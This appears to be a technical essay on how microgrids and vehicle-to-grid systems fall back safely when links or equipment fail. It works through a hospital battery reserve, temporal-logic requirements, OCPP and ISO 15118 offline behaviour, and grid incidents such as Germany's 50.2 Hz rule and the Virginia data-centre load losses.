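The grid fails at 02:00 with the storage full. The battery takes over the load, but the diesel does not start. Storage alone could carry all 2 MW for 1.5 hours, or the critical 0.8 MW for 3.75 hours. The hospital has guaranteed the critical loads two hours of supply after it disconnects the others, so that staff can repair the diesel or move patients. This sets the reserve:

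E_reserve = P_critical · T = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 MWh

The rest is available for running everything:

t_all = (E − E_reserve) / P_all = (3 − 1.6) / 2 = 0.7 hours = 42 minutes

At 02:42, the site controller disconnects 1.2 MW of ordinary load, and the critical loads can then run until 04:42.

Each minute of full supply takes 2.5 minutes of supply away from the critical loads, so 42 minutes is a maximum, not a target. If the duty engineer learns at 02:05 that the diesel's fuel pump is broken, disconnecting the ordinary loads immediately would keep the critical ones running until about 05:37.

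The guarantee has to state when the two hours begin. If they began when the grid failed, the site could run every load for (3 − 0.8 × 2) / (2 − 0.8) hours, or 70 minutes. The critical loads would then lose power at 04:00, and the hospital could still claim to have kept its promise of "two hours for critical loads".

If the diesel had started, it would have supplied half the load, and the site could have run everything for 84 minutes before reaching the reserve. The diesel could then have carried the critical loads by itself, with 0.2 MW left to recharge the battery. The site would still have needed the reserve in case the diesel stopped.

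The reserve also has to be in place before the grid fails. If the AI had sold energy during the evening and left 1 MWh, the critical loads would have power for at most 75 minutes. The hospital would have broken the mode 5 guarantee while it was still in mode 1 and fully powered.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) gives a general rule that prevents this: in a stack of controllers, a higher one must never do something a lower one would not do. Each controller has its own goal and assumptions, and the software gives control to the highest one whose assumptions still hold. In the paper's example, warehouse robots deliver complete orders if they can, partial orders if they can't, and at worst only move incoming goods into storage.

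D'Ippolito and colleagues say it is too weak to require only that the higher goal include the lower one, because two controllers can pursue the same goal by different strategies. For example, supplying every load cheaply includes supplying the critical ones, but an AI could do it with a strategy that empties the battery.

### Three requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and an arrow means "if … then". A subscript or bracket after □ or ◇ gives a time window. Signal temporal logic, the version most useful here, applies these symbols to measured quantities. In the hospital's requirements, E is the stored energy in MWh and m is the mode number.

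**A limit never exceeded.** While all loads are connected, storage never falls below the reserve:

□( m ≤ 4 → E ≥ 1.6 )

**A response within a deadline.** If storage falls to 1.64 MWh in an island with all loads, the site disconnects the ordinary loads within 60 seconds:

□( (m = 4 ∧ E ≤ 1.64) → ◇[0, 60 s] (m ≥ 5) )

**No return before a waiting time.** After disconnecting the ordinary loads, the site keeps them off for at least ten minutes:

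□( (m changes from 4 to 5) → □[0, 10 min] (m ≥ 5) )

The requirements depend on each other. At 2 MW, the site uses 0.033 MWh in 60 seconds, so a response that begins at 1.64 MWh and takes the full minute ends just above the limit. Without the waiting time, a controller could meet the deadline by disconnecting the ordinary loads for one second and then reconnecting them.

Zhang, Olama and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used another way to rule out such a brief response. In their simulated microgrid, which had a diesel generator and two wind turbines, the frequency could never be more than 0.5 Hz from nominal. If the deviation Δf reached 0.45 Hz, it had to return within that limit in one second and stay there:

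□( |Δf| ≥ 0.45 → ◇[0, 1 s] □( |Δf| ≤ 0.45 ) )

The second □ requires the frequency to stay within the limit. Zhang, Olama and colleagues note that grid codes and protection relays also commonly combine a level with a permitted time, which a plain limit cannot express.

Signal temporal logic also measures how close a system came to breaking a requirement. For the reserve, this margin is the smallest value of E − 1.6 while all loads are connected. In the worst case above, it is about 0.007 MWh, or 12 seconds of full load. An error of 1% of capacity in the charge reading would be 0.03 MWh, more than four times the margin. If the reading can be wrong by 5%, the site should begin disconnecting loads with 0.15 MWh more in the battery, which shortens full supply by 4.5 minutes.

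### From a list of modes to permitted transitions

The requirements still leave open which moves a controller should allow. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys supervisory control theory, which derives the allowed moves from a model of the events that can occur. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as reconnecting a load or giving the AI control, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown or the loss of a message.

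A supervisor can enforce a specification only if, after every permitted sequence of events, the specification also permits any uncontrollable event that could come next. Suppose the AI has discharged the hospital's battery to 1.5 MWh while the grid is healthy. The grid could fail at any moment, making the two-hour guarantee impossible to keep. Since the supervisor cannot prevent the failure, it must forbid the AI from discharging the battery that far.

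The AI's floor must be 1.64 MWh because the site may need a minute to disconnect its ordinary loads. The commitment made for islanded operation therefore also limits the AI during normal operation.

A supervisor that prevented every controllable event might satisfy many specifications but be useless. The goal in the theory is therefore the least restrictive supervisor, which prevents only the events it must. The system must also be nonblocking, meaning that it can always reach a state marked as a completed task. For the hospital, the marked states could be normal operation and an orderly shutdown.

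For moves down the hospital's list, the result could be this:

| From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|
| AI dispatch | AI dispatch within the last valid limits | The link fails |
| Either AI mode | Local rules while connected | The AI fails a check, the limits expire or the grid fails |
| Local rules while connected | Island with all loads | The grid fails and storage is above 1.64 MWh |
| Local rules while connected | Island with critical loads only | The grid fails and storage is at or below 1.64 MWh |
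| Local rules while connected | Shut down | The grid fails and the site cannot run safely as an island |
| Island with all loads | Island with critical loads only | Storage falls to 1.64 MWh |
| Either island mode | Shut down | Protection fails or storage runs out |

The controller always switches from AI dispatch to local rules before it enters an island mode, so engineers need to test only one way of entering each mode. The extra step adds no delay because the local rules already run underneath the AI.

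The theory's supervisor normally prevents events rather than causing them, but the hospital has to disconnect loads. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, note that engineers can model such forced actions when they need to. The basic theory also records the order of events but not their timing, so the 60-second deadline still needs temporal logic or a model with clocks.

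### Two failures at once

*Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) points out that a fault-tolerant design usually assumes a limit on how many things fail together, and that actual failures sometimes exceed it. The hospital's night is an example, and it is more likely than it seems. A diesel generator can be broken for months without anyone knowing, because nobody needs it until the grid fails. If one start in 50 fails, one grid outage in 50 is a double failure, however rare outages are. The outage may also cut power to the router that carries the utility's messages.

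An ordered list allows a simple rule for this. If several triggers arrive together, the site enters the lowest mode that any of them requires:

m_new = max(m₁, m₂, …)

The result does not depend on which message arrives first. If the link fails (mode 2) and the grid fails (mode 4), the site forms an island in either order. Losing the diesel does not change the mode, but it cuts the longest stay from 84 minutes to 42, so the site controller has to recalculate the time limit after every failure.

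### Conflicting triggers

The lowest mode can do more harm than a higher one. If a smoke detector in the battery room triggers a shutdown, the rule above cuts power to the ventilators, even if the detector is faulty. A designer could require a second detector to confirm the smoke before the site leaves mode 5, but this would delay the response to a real fire. Logic alone can't determine which risk to accept, so the hospital has to decide beforehand.

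Two sensible rules can also block each other. Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors that each work well separately can bring a system to a standstill together if their objectives conflict. Suppose one hospital rule forbids using the battery to start the diesel generator when storage is below the reserve, and another forbids recharging the battery until the diesel is running. If staff repair the diesel at 03:30, when the battery holds 0.96 MWh and is below the reserve, the rules prevent both starting the diesel and recharging the battery. The battery then runs down and the hospital shuts down, even though its generator works. Engineers would find this conflict if they checked the two rules together for blocking.

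When several devices share control, more than one may be able to respond to a failure. *Coordinated Failure Response and Recovery in a Decentralized Microgrid Architecture* (Bani-Ahmed, Rashidi and Nasiri) reports a test of such a case on a real-time simulator connected to control hardware. The controller of a gas generator failed while the microgrid was running as an island, and either the battery's controller or the one at the grid connection could have responded. Because the battery was nearly empty, the microgrid reconnected to the grid and shut down both its generators. If it had been unable to reconnect, it would have had to shed load and might have kept the second generator running. The controllers could coordinate because they shared their status and followed the same decision procedure.

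### Modes nobody planned

A site may end up in a mode that is not on the list. Zhang, Ghasaei and Iravani (2019), in *Transient Study of an Automata-Based Microgrid Supervisory Control*, found such a gap in a supervisor they had derived with the theory above. Their simulated island had a 3 MW battery that held the voltage and frequency, a solar plant and a standby generator. When the load fell by 1 MW, the surplus solar power charged the battery. At 98% charge, the battery disconnected to protect itself, leaving no source to set the frequency. Five seconds later the load rose again, and the microgrid collapsed.

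The supervisor followed its model correctly, but the model had no event for the battery disconnecting itself. The researchers added a mode in which the generator takes over at 90% charge and the battery may only discharge. The microgrid then survived a sudden load increase of 0.7 MW, compared with the 1 MW increase that had caused the collapse. The hospital's engineers should therefore list every way a component can protect itself, such as a battery tripping when it overheats, and include each one in the model as an uncontrollable event.

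Entry conditions can also leave gaps between modes. Suppose mode 3 assumes that the grid voltage is within 10% of normal, and mode 4 begins when the voltage disappears. If the voltage stays at 80% of normal for an hour, neither mode applies. Engineers can check for such gaps by confirming that at least one mode's assumptions hold in every possible situation.

A catch-all mode covers any case the other modes miss, but it still needs a defined action. D'Ippolito and colleagues put a controller at the bottom of their stack that has no assumptions, provides no guarantees and permits any action. This is convenient in a proof, but a hospital can't accept it because the last mode there has to open specific breakers in a specific order.

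When software derives a controller from assumptions and guarantees, the controller only has to meet the guarantees while the assumptions hold. Georgescu and colleagues explain that this can make unplanned situations dangerous, because the controller may behave arbitrarily once an assumption fails. Their method uses the observed failure to revise the specification, giving up as few guarantees as possible.

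In one example from Georgescu and colleagues, a controller shares a data connection between two devices and assumes that nobody ever locks it. When somebody does, an earlier method repairs the specification by dropping both the assumption and a guarantee. They instead assume that every lock eventually opens, which preserves all the guarantees. In their five case studies, they found revisions that preserved every original guarantee.

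The hospital can use the same idea. The assumption that the diesel starts when the grid fails was false that night, but staff may still be able to start it within two hours of disconnecting the ordinary loads. If so, the critical loads never lose power. The revised assumption needs a deadline because a patient who needs power at 04:42 can't wait until noon for the diesel to start.

### Who chooses which customers lose power

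None of these methods can determine what belongs in the critical 0.8 MW. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2017) describes programs that fall back to a critical subset of their requirements when faults make it impossible to meet them all, but somebody still has to choose the subset. Ramadge and Wonham likewise take the desired behaviour as given.

One reason to fix the list of protected loads in advance, rather than let the AI choose them, is that ranking patients' needs is a medical and ethical judgement, which an AI trained to reduce costs has not learned to make. Staff also need to know in advance which sockets will stay live, so that they can plug an infusion pump into the right one. The drawback is that a fixed list may protect an empty operating theatre at two in the morning while a dialysis machine in another wing loses power, whereas an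 AI with current data could account for which rooms are in use.

It would be more sensible for clinicians and engineers to set the ranking, and for the AI to point out where it no longer matches how the hospital uses its rooms. Staff could then approve changes before an outage. They should also rank the loads within the critical group. If 0.3 MW of that group can be shut off when mode 5 begins, the reserve lasts 3.2 hours instead of two.

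The same question is harder on a public network, where the people who lose power have no say at the time. In Chile's blackout, disconnecting feeders with a lot of rooftop solar gave the grid little relief. An optimiser that maximised only relief would keep disconnecting streets without solar panels, which may be the poorer ones. A regulator could prevent this by requiring rotation or limiting how often any one area loses power, but the optimiser would then have to disconnect more customers to get the same relief.

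### The objection to more modes

Every added mode brings transitions that engineers may never have tested, and a site uses its lowest modes only in its worst conditions. A controller with n modes has n(n − 1) possible transitions, or 30 for six modes and 132 for twelve. Equipment states multiply the number of cases. The revised microgrid of Zhang, Ghasaei and Iravani had 162 states and 1,296 transitions, too many to design reliably by hand. Wonham and colleagues calculate that ten machines with five states each have about 10 million combinations.

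The answer is to have few modes and let failures move the site only to lower ones. Six modes then allow 15 possible descents, and sending every island entry through local rules reduces these to the nine in the hospital's table. The hospital's equipment still adds combinations. Suppose the diesel can be off, starting, running or failed, storage can be above its reserve, below it or empty, and the link, the grid and the switch each have two states. The six modes then give 576 combinations, which a computer can check exhaustively, although there are too many to test on a real site.

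A short list of modes can work on real equipment. *Grid-Aware Islanding and Resynchronisation of AC/DC Microgrids* (2025) describes an October 2024 experiment in which a microgrid separated from the grid and reconnected using only four modes: grid-connected, prepare for island, island and resynchronisation. The designers made two transitions, prepare for island and resynchronisation, into modes so that each has its own conditions and engineers can test it separately.

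A logical check does not cover the electrical behavior during a transition. When the battery and generator in the study by Zhang, Ghasaei and Iravani exchanged roles, the frequency briefly reached 64.7 Hz on a 60 Hz system. If their commands arrived more than 100 milliseconds apart, the microgrid could have either no source or two sources setting the frequency for long enough to break its limits. Engineers therefore have to simulate or test each permitted transition with realistic delays, which is feasible for nine transitions but much less so for 132.

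Having few modes also gives up some flexibility. Chu and colleagues have software calculate the smallest weakening the situation requires, instead of choosing from a fixed list. At the hospital, such software might disconnect only 0.6 MW at 02:00, which would let the remaining 1.4 MW run for an hour before storage reached the reserve. But the result depends on a model of the situation, and nurses could not know beforehand which equipment would stop. A designer who wants the 0.6 MW disconnection could add it as another fixed mode with its own list of loads.

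Strict one-way descent can also be wrong. The microgrid that Bani-Ahmed and colleagues tested reconnected to a healthy grid when its island was failing, which is a move up the list. Under a strict rule, it would have shed load even though the grid could have supplied all of it. The hospital could allow emergency reconnection as a tenth transition if its engineers test it as thoroughly as the other nine.

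## Batteries and electric vehicles that lose contact with their operator

The hospital's engineers could plan its modes around a battery that stays in the building, but an electric car that supplies the grid may be gone by morning, and its owner expects it to be charged by then. Commands to the car also pass through several controllers made by different companies, so the effect of a lost connection depends on which link failed.

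### The control chain

In a typical vehicle-to-grid fleet, the aggregator's software decides how much power the cars should draw or supply and sends schedules to the charging stations, often through the station operator's server. Many servers and stations communicate using the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP). Version 2.1 supports bidirectional charging and treats stations and cars as DERs, according to iTeh Standards' *Open Charge Point Protocol 2.1*. The station exchanges messages with the car over the charging cable, commonly under ISO 15118.

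Inside the car, the battery management system monitors the cells and limits their current. During direct-current (DC) charging, it requests a current in each message cycle, and the station supplies that current within its own electrical limits. *Quantifying Realizable Flexibility Limits in Fast and Ultra-Fast EV Charging* (2026) explains that the battery management system therefore governs how charging power changes over a session. An aggregator may request 50 kW and get 12 kW because the battery is cold or nearly full. The battery management system applies physical limits to every order without checking whether the order is genuine, as an AI that refused commands would have to. The scheduler therefore has to plan with the power the car reports rather than the power the scheduler requested.

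| Link that fails | What still works | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator to the operator's server | The server can still reach the station | The station follows its current schedule until that ends or the operator replaces it |
| Server to station | The station and the car | The station follows stored schedules, for as long as each one allows |
| Station to car | Each can only protect itself | Power stops, usually within seconds |
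| Car's charging controller to its battery management system | The station | The car ends the session and disconnects its battery |

An aggregator that loses contact with a home battery still knows where the battery is. Löser and colleagues could estimate the charge of an unreachable battery because it stayed connected to the microgrid. An unreachable car may have been driven away, so the aggregator should plan on no supply from it but still allow for the load it would add by charging.

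### When the station goes offline

In OCPP, an instruction about power over time is a charging profile. A station can store several profiles at different stack levels, and a higher level takes precedence over a lower one. Version 2.1 lets the sender limit how long a profile stays valid after the station goes offline, using a field called maxOfflineDuration. HexDocs' *ocpp/v2_1/datatype/charging_profile*, the documentation of a software library for the protocol, describes three cases:

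- If the value is 0, the profile is invalid as soon as the station is offline.
- If the value is a number of seconds, the profile becomes invalid after that time and the station reverts to a valid profile at a lower level.
- If the field is absent, the profile stays valid with no offline time limit.

Suppose an aggregator sends a level 5 profile that discharges a car at 7 kW from 18:00 to 21:00, which the station may follow for up to 900 seconds while offline. The installer has also stored a level 0 profile that charges at 2 kW. If the station goes offline at 18:20, it keeps discharging the car until 18:35, then starts charging it at 2 kW. This is a 9 kW change in power, so the station should make it gradually.

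If the link returns at 19:00, the discharge profile becomes valid again. The aggregator can prevent this by setting a second field, invalidAfterOfflineDuration, which makes the profile permanently invalid once the time limit has passed. Permanent invalidation is usually better for discharging, because the aggregator may have bought the missing power elsewhere by then.

Both fields are optional, and the old instruction continues if they are omitted. If the aggregator also omits the profile's end date, and the schedule inside it has no end, an offline station could keep discharging a car until the battery management system stops it. A station with no lower profile to revert to may instead charge at the highest rate its hardware allows. Installers should therefore store a modest level 0 profile before the station first connects.

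### When the car and the station lose contact

ISO 15118-20 (ISO, 2022), the second generation of the International Organization for Standardization's standard for messages between cars and charging stations, covers bidirectional power. In its dynamic control mode, the station controls the power flow by sending the car set-points. The car and station exchange requests and responses, and timers monitor each exchange and the whole sequence. A failure in one direction therefore interrupts the exchange for both, which avoids the one-way failures that simple heartbeats can miss. When a timer expires, the waiting controller starts its error handling.

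According to *Brokenwire* (2022), the earlier parts of the standard require a DC fast-charging session that loses communication to halt immediately and stop transferring power. The car and station can then start a new session or, in limited cases, continue charging with a simpler signal. In *EVECTOR* (2026), researchers blocked all messages between software versions of a car and a station, and the session ended after a two-second timeout.

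Stopping is the right response when a charging station loses communication with the vehicle, although it would be a poor response to a lost internet connection. A nearly full battery needs less and less current, so a station that kept supplying the current the vehicle last requested could overcharge it. The loss of communication may also mean that the cable is damaged.

Restarting the session while the owner is asleep is harder. In *Seamless Retry for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Watt, Savargaonkar and colleagues (2024) recommend that DC stations and cars retry automatically after a failed attempt. The station and car pause for 4 to 10 seconds, reset the session while keeping the driver's payment authorisation where possible, and try again. The retry period lasts 160 to 610 seconds and begins shortly after the driver plugs in, so if a driver plugs in at 18:00 and communication fails at 02:00,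 the period ended nearly eight hours earlier. The car can start a new retry period by waking the connection itself, and cars that discharge overnight should probably do so. Some older cars stay locked in a fault state until somebody unplugs them.

### How often the links fail

Watt, Savargaonkar and Gadamsetty (2025) collected feedback from charging companies for *Timeouts Best Practices* and found that badly chosen timeouts end sessions that could have succeeded. For example, the standard allows 60 seconds for authorisation, but drivers often need longer to present a valid payment method, so the paper's recommended limit is 140 seconds. Watt et al. also warn that manufacturers often set timeouts outside the permitted range, which makes it harder for equipment from different companies to work together.

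*ISO 15118-2 Timeout Behavior Analysis*, by the test company QualityLogic, is more reassuring. Very few messages in the recorded traffic exceeded their time limits, and the company saw no reason to relax the limits. The sample was very small and contained a disproportionate number of problem sessions. The two findings are compatible if the machines usually answer each other in time and most of the trouble comes from people and slow hardware at the start of a session. In that case, a car that has been connected for hours would rarely time out without a real fault.

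There is much less evidence about discharging cars. ACM, a vehicle test centre in Michigan, reported that one pairing of car and charger met the criteria for bidirectional power under ISO 15118-20 at a 2025 event where manufacturers tested them together. Three pairings passed the test for starting to charge under that standard. These results show that the messages can work, but not how often they fail at people's homes over a winter. Field trial operators could provide that evidence by publishing, for each discharge event, how many cars were plugged in, how many stations were offline and how many sessions ended early.

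AI that manages charging sites has a similar gap. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes agents trained mainly on the older ISO 15118-2 and leaves full coverage of failures specific to ISO 15118-20, which added bidirectional power, to future work. Until that work is done, such an agent may help diagnose a failed discharge, but fixed rules should decide whether to restart discharging.

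### Britain's rule for lost connections

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) apply to most home and workplace charge points sold in Great Britain, but not to public charge points or those of 50 kW or more. Under Regulation 7, a charge point must be configured so that it "remains capable of charging an electric vehicle" if it loses its network connection.

The rule sets no charging rate or deadline, and it does not mention discharging. A charge point would seem to comply whether it delivers 1.4 kW or 7 kW after losing its connection.

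Regulation 10 provides a more specific fallback by requiring charge points to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00. The owner can change or remove these default hours, and the charge point can follow them without a connection because they are pre-set in the device. But the requirement does not apply to a charge point sold with an agreement to adjust its charging for the grid, if its configuration and paperwork match that agreement. Some of the charge points that depend most on an aggregator may therefore have no stored off-peak hours, in which case their offline behaviour depends on the contract and the manufacturer.

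The regulations also require a charge point to notify its owner if it detects an unauthorised change to its software, and to make no other use of the communications network. Read with Regulation 7, this implies that it should still be able to charge a car. Together, the two rules amount to cutting the data connection while staying electrically connected, although the altered software may still control the charging.

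### Choosing a default

Suppose a car has been supplying the grid and its charging station loses contact with its operator at 21:00. The battery holds 20 kWh at that point, and the owner needs 45 kWh by 07:00. The charger can deliver 7 kW, of which 90% reaches the battery. Fifty cars in this position share a transformer with 150 kW of spare capacity overnight.

| Default | Energy in the battery at 07:00 | Load from 50 cars | Effect on the wider grid |
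|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 kWh | None | No support, but no added load |
| Charge at 1.4 kW | 32.6 kWh | 70 kW | A small, predictable load |
| Charge at 7 kW | 45 kWh, reached at about 01:00 | 350 kW | A large load in the evening |
| Respond to frequency only | About 20 kWh | Near zero on average | Support during imbalances |
| Charge just fast enough | 45 kWh | 139 kW | A moderate load that can pause if the frequency falls |

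If an electric vehicle stops charging when it loses contact with its operator, the transformer is protected but the owner is left 25 kWh short. Charging at full rate suits the owner but overloads the transformer. Responding only to frequency helps the grid but does not charge the car.

The last default uses the lowest constant power that meets the owner's deadline:

P = (E_need − E) / (η·t)

Here E_need is the energy the owner needs, E is the energy in the battery, η is the charging efficiency and t is the time left. In the example, P is 25 / (0.9 × 10), or about 2.8 kW. If the car also pauses charging when the frequency falls, it supports the grid without exporting power.

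Under this default, an owner who has to leave unexpectedly at 02:00 would have only 32.5 kWh. The station could reduce that risk by charging quickly to a minimum the owner has chosen and then slowing down. The default also works only if the station has the departure time and the battery's charge. If it has neither, a low fixed rate is safer for the transformer.

The owner's deadline also limits how long an offline station can wait to start charging. The car needs almost four hours at full power, so charging must start by about 03:00. After that, the car is no longer in a recoverable state, because the fallback can't meet the owner's requirement. The time limit on a discharge profile should therefore depend on the owner's deadline as well as the energy in the battery and the spare capacity on the feeder.

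A different approach is to limit the whole house. In *Dealing with a digitalised grid if the internet breaks down*, Lawton (2019), of the British energy innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, described a fully loaded network that loses contact with thousands of homes at 6 pm on a cold winter's day. Lawton considered three fallbacks for a home's energy management system. It could disconnect the house, which would protect the network but cause unnecessary power cuts. It could cap the household's demand so that the network could not overload. Or it could use AI to learn which local voltages had coincided with the operator's past instructions, and act on the voltage alone when the link failed.

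Lawton thought a fixed cap would have to be so low that it would cause great inconvenience. If a transformer can supply 2 kW per house when every house draws power at once, a 2 kW cap would rule out an ordinary British kettle, which takes about 3 kW. Capping only the car charger is much less inconvenient, because charging can usually wait a few hours.

Lawton believed the voltage method could work but offered it as a way to explore the problem rather than as a solution, and wanted it tested in real homes. Its main weakness is that the pattern changes if a crew connects the street to another transformer, and a home that has lost its link would not be warned. A cautious designer could let the learned rule reduce charging below the stored default but never raise it above that level.

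### When the car acts as a generator

A car that feeds power to the street is a DER, so it has to stop feeding power within the time limit for unintentional islands. The message timeouts described above do not enforce this limit. If a group of cars keeps a street live after the main grid fails, the charging stations still have power and their messages to the cars continue normally, so the inverter has to detect the island itself.

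With DC charging, the inverter is in the station, so an installer can set it to follow the local rules. With alternating-current (AC) charging, the inverter is in the car, which may later connect in another country. An amendment to ISO 15118-20 addresses this by adding messages for cars that act as DERs through an AC connection. ISO closed voting on the final draft in April 2026. The draft defines ranges of voltage and frequency in which a car must trip, may trip or must briefly stop supplying power. After a brief stop, the car may resume at once, but after a trip it must wait for permission and for voltage and frequency to be within range.

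A car should use these settings only at the station that supplied them. If the next station sends none, the car should treat the old settings as out of date and charge without discharging.

Software tests cannot show whether a car stops in time. ISO (2026) published a test plan for DC charging under ISO 15118-20 that checks messages and timeouts but does not require any power to flow. A car or station that passes could still have an inverter that responds too slowly.

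### Supplying a house during a blackout

A car or home battery may power a house during a blackout only if a switch separates the house from the street. The contacts of such a switch can weld together when they carry a very large current, so an order to open does not prove that it opened. A home controller can check in four steps:

1. The inverter stops when the grid fails, and the controller opens the switch.
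2. The controller reads a mirror contact, a small extra contact linked mechanically to the main ones so that it cannot close while any of them is stuck closed.
3. The inverter raises the house's voltage slowly while a sensor measures the street side of the switch.
4. If the street-side voltage rises in step with the house's, the inverter stops at once. Otherwise it continues to full voltage.

The third step is necessary because a meter reads zero on a dead street whether the switch is open or closed. If the two checks disagree, the house should stay dark, because powering it with the switch closed could electrocute a line worker. The controller should make both checks locally, and neither the aggregator nor an AI scheduler should be able to override them. While separated, the house also needs its own connection between neutral and earth, as any island does.

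How much charge an electric car should keep in reserve depends on whether it can recharge. While the grid is working, the car can discharge below the level its owner needs in the morning, as long as there is enough time to recharge. During a blackout, any energy it supplies to the house is unavailable for the next journey. If the car holds 45 kWh and the owner wants to keep 20 kWh for an emergency trip, 25 kWh is available. After losses of 10%, this can run a fridge, lights and a router drawing a total of 0.7 kW for 32 hours, or a whole house drawing 2 kW for about 11 hours.

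If the blackout had begun at 21:00 in the earlier example, when the car held only 20 kWh, nothing would have been left for the house. An owner who wants backup power must therefore set a higher minimum charge for everyday trading and earn less from it. A fixed battery needs a similar minimum. Three kilowatt-hours, on top of the small amount kept for restarting, would run the same essentials for nearly four hours.

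The minimum charge level is best stored in the car, because the station depends on the car for the battery's current charge level. ISO 15118-20 has fields for a car to send a preferred energy range for bidirectional use, but the test plan treats support for them as optional. An aggregator should check that a car sends this range before relying on it.

Starting the backup supply can also be difficult. The car will not supply power until it has exchanged messages with the station, but in a blackout the station has no power to send them. A small battery in the station solves this. Digital certificates can also prevent the supply from starting. Under the draft amendment, a home station that supports automatic authorisation has to send the car evidence from an online service that its certificates are still valid. If the internet has been down for longer than that evidence lasts, the car could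 reject the connection during a blackout. Manufacturers should test backup supply with the internet disconnected for several days.

If the car is the house's only power source, the power goes off when the car leaves. The driver should end the session at the station first, so that the inverter can shut down in an orderly way. A household with someone on a ventilator needs a fixed battery that can take over before the driver unplugs the car.

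## When many devices fall back at once

A car that switches from supplying the grid at 7 kW to charging at 7 kW raises demand by 14 kW. That is negligible for one car, but if 100,000 cars switched in the same second, they could set off load shedding. The designer of a fallback therefore has to check its combined effect on the grid, as well as whether it leaves each device in a state that suits its owner.

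Suppose 100,000 cars are discharging at 7 kW when their aggregator's server fails, and each has a stored instruction to charge at 7 kW after losing contact. Counting discharge as negative demand, the change is

ΔP = N·(P_after − P_before) = 100,000 × (7 − (−7)) kW = 1.4 GW

On the 10 GW grid with H = 4 seconds from the earlier examples, the frequency would start to fall at 0.875 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz, where load shedding begins, in about 1.1 seconds. If the cars spread the same change evenly over 10 minutes, demand would rise by 140 MW a minute. Generators with 5% droop could meet each minute's rise with a frequency drop of 0.035 Hz, and automatic generation control would have time to correct it.

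### How separate devices come to act together

Independent failures do little harm. If each of the 100,000 cars has a one in a thousand chance of losing its link in a given hour, about 100 cars fall back in that hour and add 1.4 MW. The number of cars falling back would almost never exceed 150. A server fault, however, cuts off all 100,000 together.

Shared thresholds also make many devices fall back at once. Devices with the same frequency limit reach it at the same moment wherever they are on the grid. A fault on a high-voltage line lowers the voltage across a whole district, so devices there with the same voltage limit can reach it together.

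Devices with the same timeout fall back at the same time after the original failure. If every charging station may follow its last instruction for 900 seconds while offline, the whole fleet switches 15 minutes after the server fails. The holding period gives operators time to prepare, but it doesn't reduce the change in load. Devices that share software can also fail together for less visible reasons, such as a bug in one update or a security certificate that expires on every device at midnight.

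Copies of one neural network are an extreme case of shared software, because they produce identical outputs from identical inputs. If the network's output changes sharply at some frequency, the whole fleet shares a threshold that no one specified. Testing one device may not show that this threshold is a problem, so engineers need to simulate many copies connected to the same grid.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

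Germany's official rules once set a dangerous common threshold by requiring small solar inverters, from the mid-2000s, to disconnect immediately if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. The rule made sense for a single rooftop because a high frequency means the grid has too much generation, and at the time there were too few solar systems for their combined response to matter.

By 2011, German rooftop solar panels could supply many gigawatts on a sunny day, while the continental European grid held fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. A modest surplus that pushed the frequency just past 50.2 Hz could have disconnected several times that much generation in a fraction of a second, turning the surplus into a severe shortage. The mass disconnection never happened, but the frequency had already risen well above 50.2 Hz in the north-eastern part of Europe's grid when the grid split into three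 in November 2006, before most of the panels existed.

The repair replaced the single switch-off point with a gradual reduction in output. Above 50.2 Hz, a newer inverter reduces its output by 40% for each further hertz, and it disconnects only at 51.5 Hz. If 10 GW of solar generation followed this rule, a rise to 50.3 Hz would remove 0.4 GW instead of all 10 GW. Some older inverters could not reduce their output gradually, so engineers could give them different switch-off points between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz.

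New systems were easy to cover, but a 2012 regulation also required changes to around 300,000 existing ones, which took years. One rule had become an expensive problem because so many devices followed it before anyone calculated the combined effect.

### Virginia, 10 July 2024

Data centres have since created a similar problem on the demand side. Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, and two similar faults there, two years apart, provide a natural experiment in simultaneous fallback.

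At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how automatic reclosing re-energised the line several times while the fault remained, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Protection cleared every fault correctly, in 66 milliseconds or less, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time. About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres whose own controls had moved them to backup power.

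A data centre typically has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over almost instantly when the grid voltage dips. A battery UPS usually returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, but a design that uses a flywheel and a diesel engine generally stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand.

Some sites also count dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they transfer to backup and stay there until staff reconnect them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. (The wind turbines that cut their output in South Australia in 2016 also counted dips.)

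The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which produce reactive power. Neither change threatened the grid. It was more worrying that most of the lost demand disconnected at the same dip, even though the sites used many kinds of equipment and control settings. Buying from different manufacturers gives little protection if their customers choose the same counting rule.

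### Virginia, 22 July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free of its fitting on a 230 kV line in the same region. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from the utility Dominion Energy and PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states. Protection again cleared each fault correctly and data centres again moved to backup power, but this time the grid lost their load in two waves.

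Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of load at 07:56:33, and the voltage rose. At 07:57:40, Dominion recorded a further loss of 1,099 MW, which PJM attributes to the high voltage. The mechanism was the same as in the Iberian cascade, except that customers, rather than power stations, were disconnecting.

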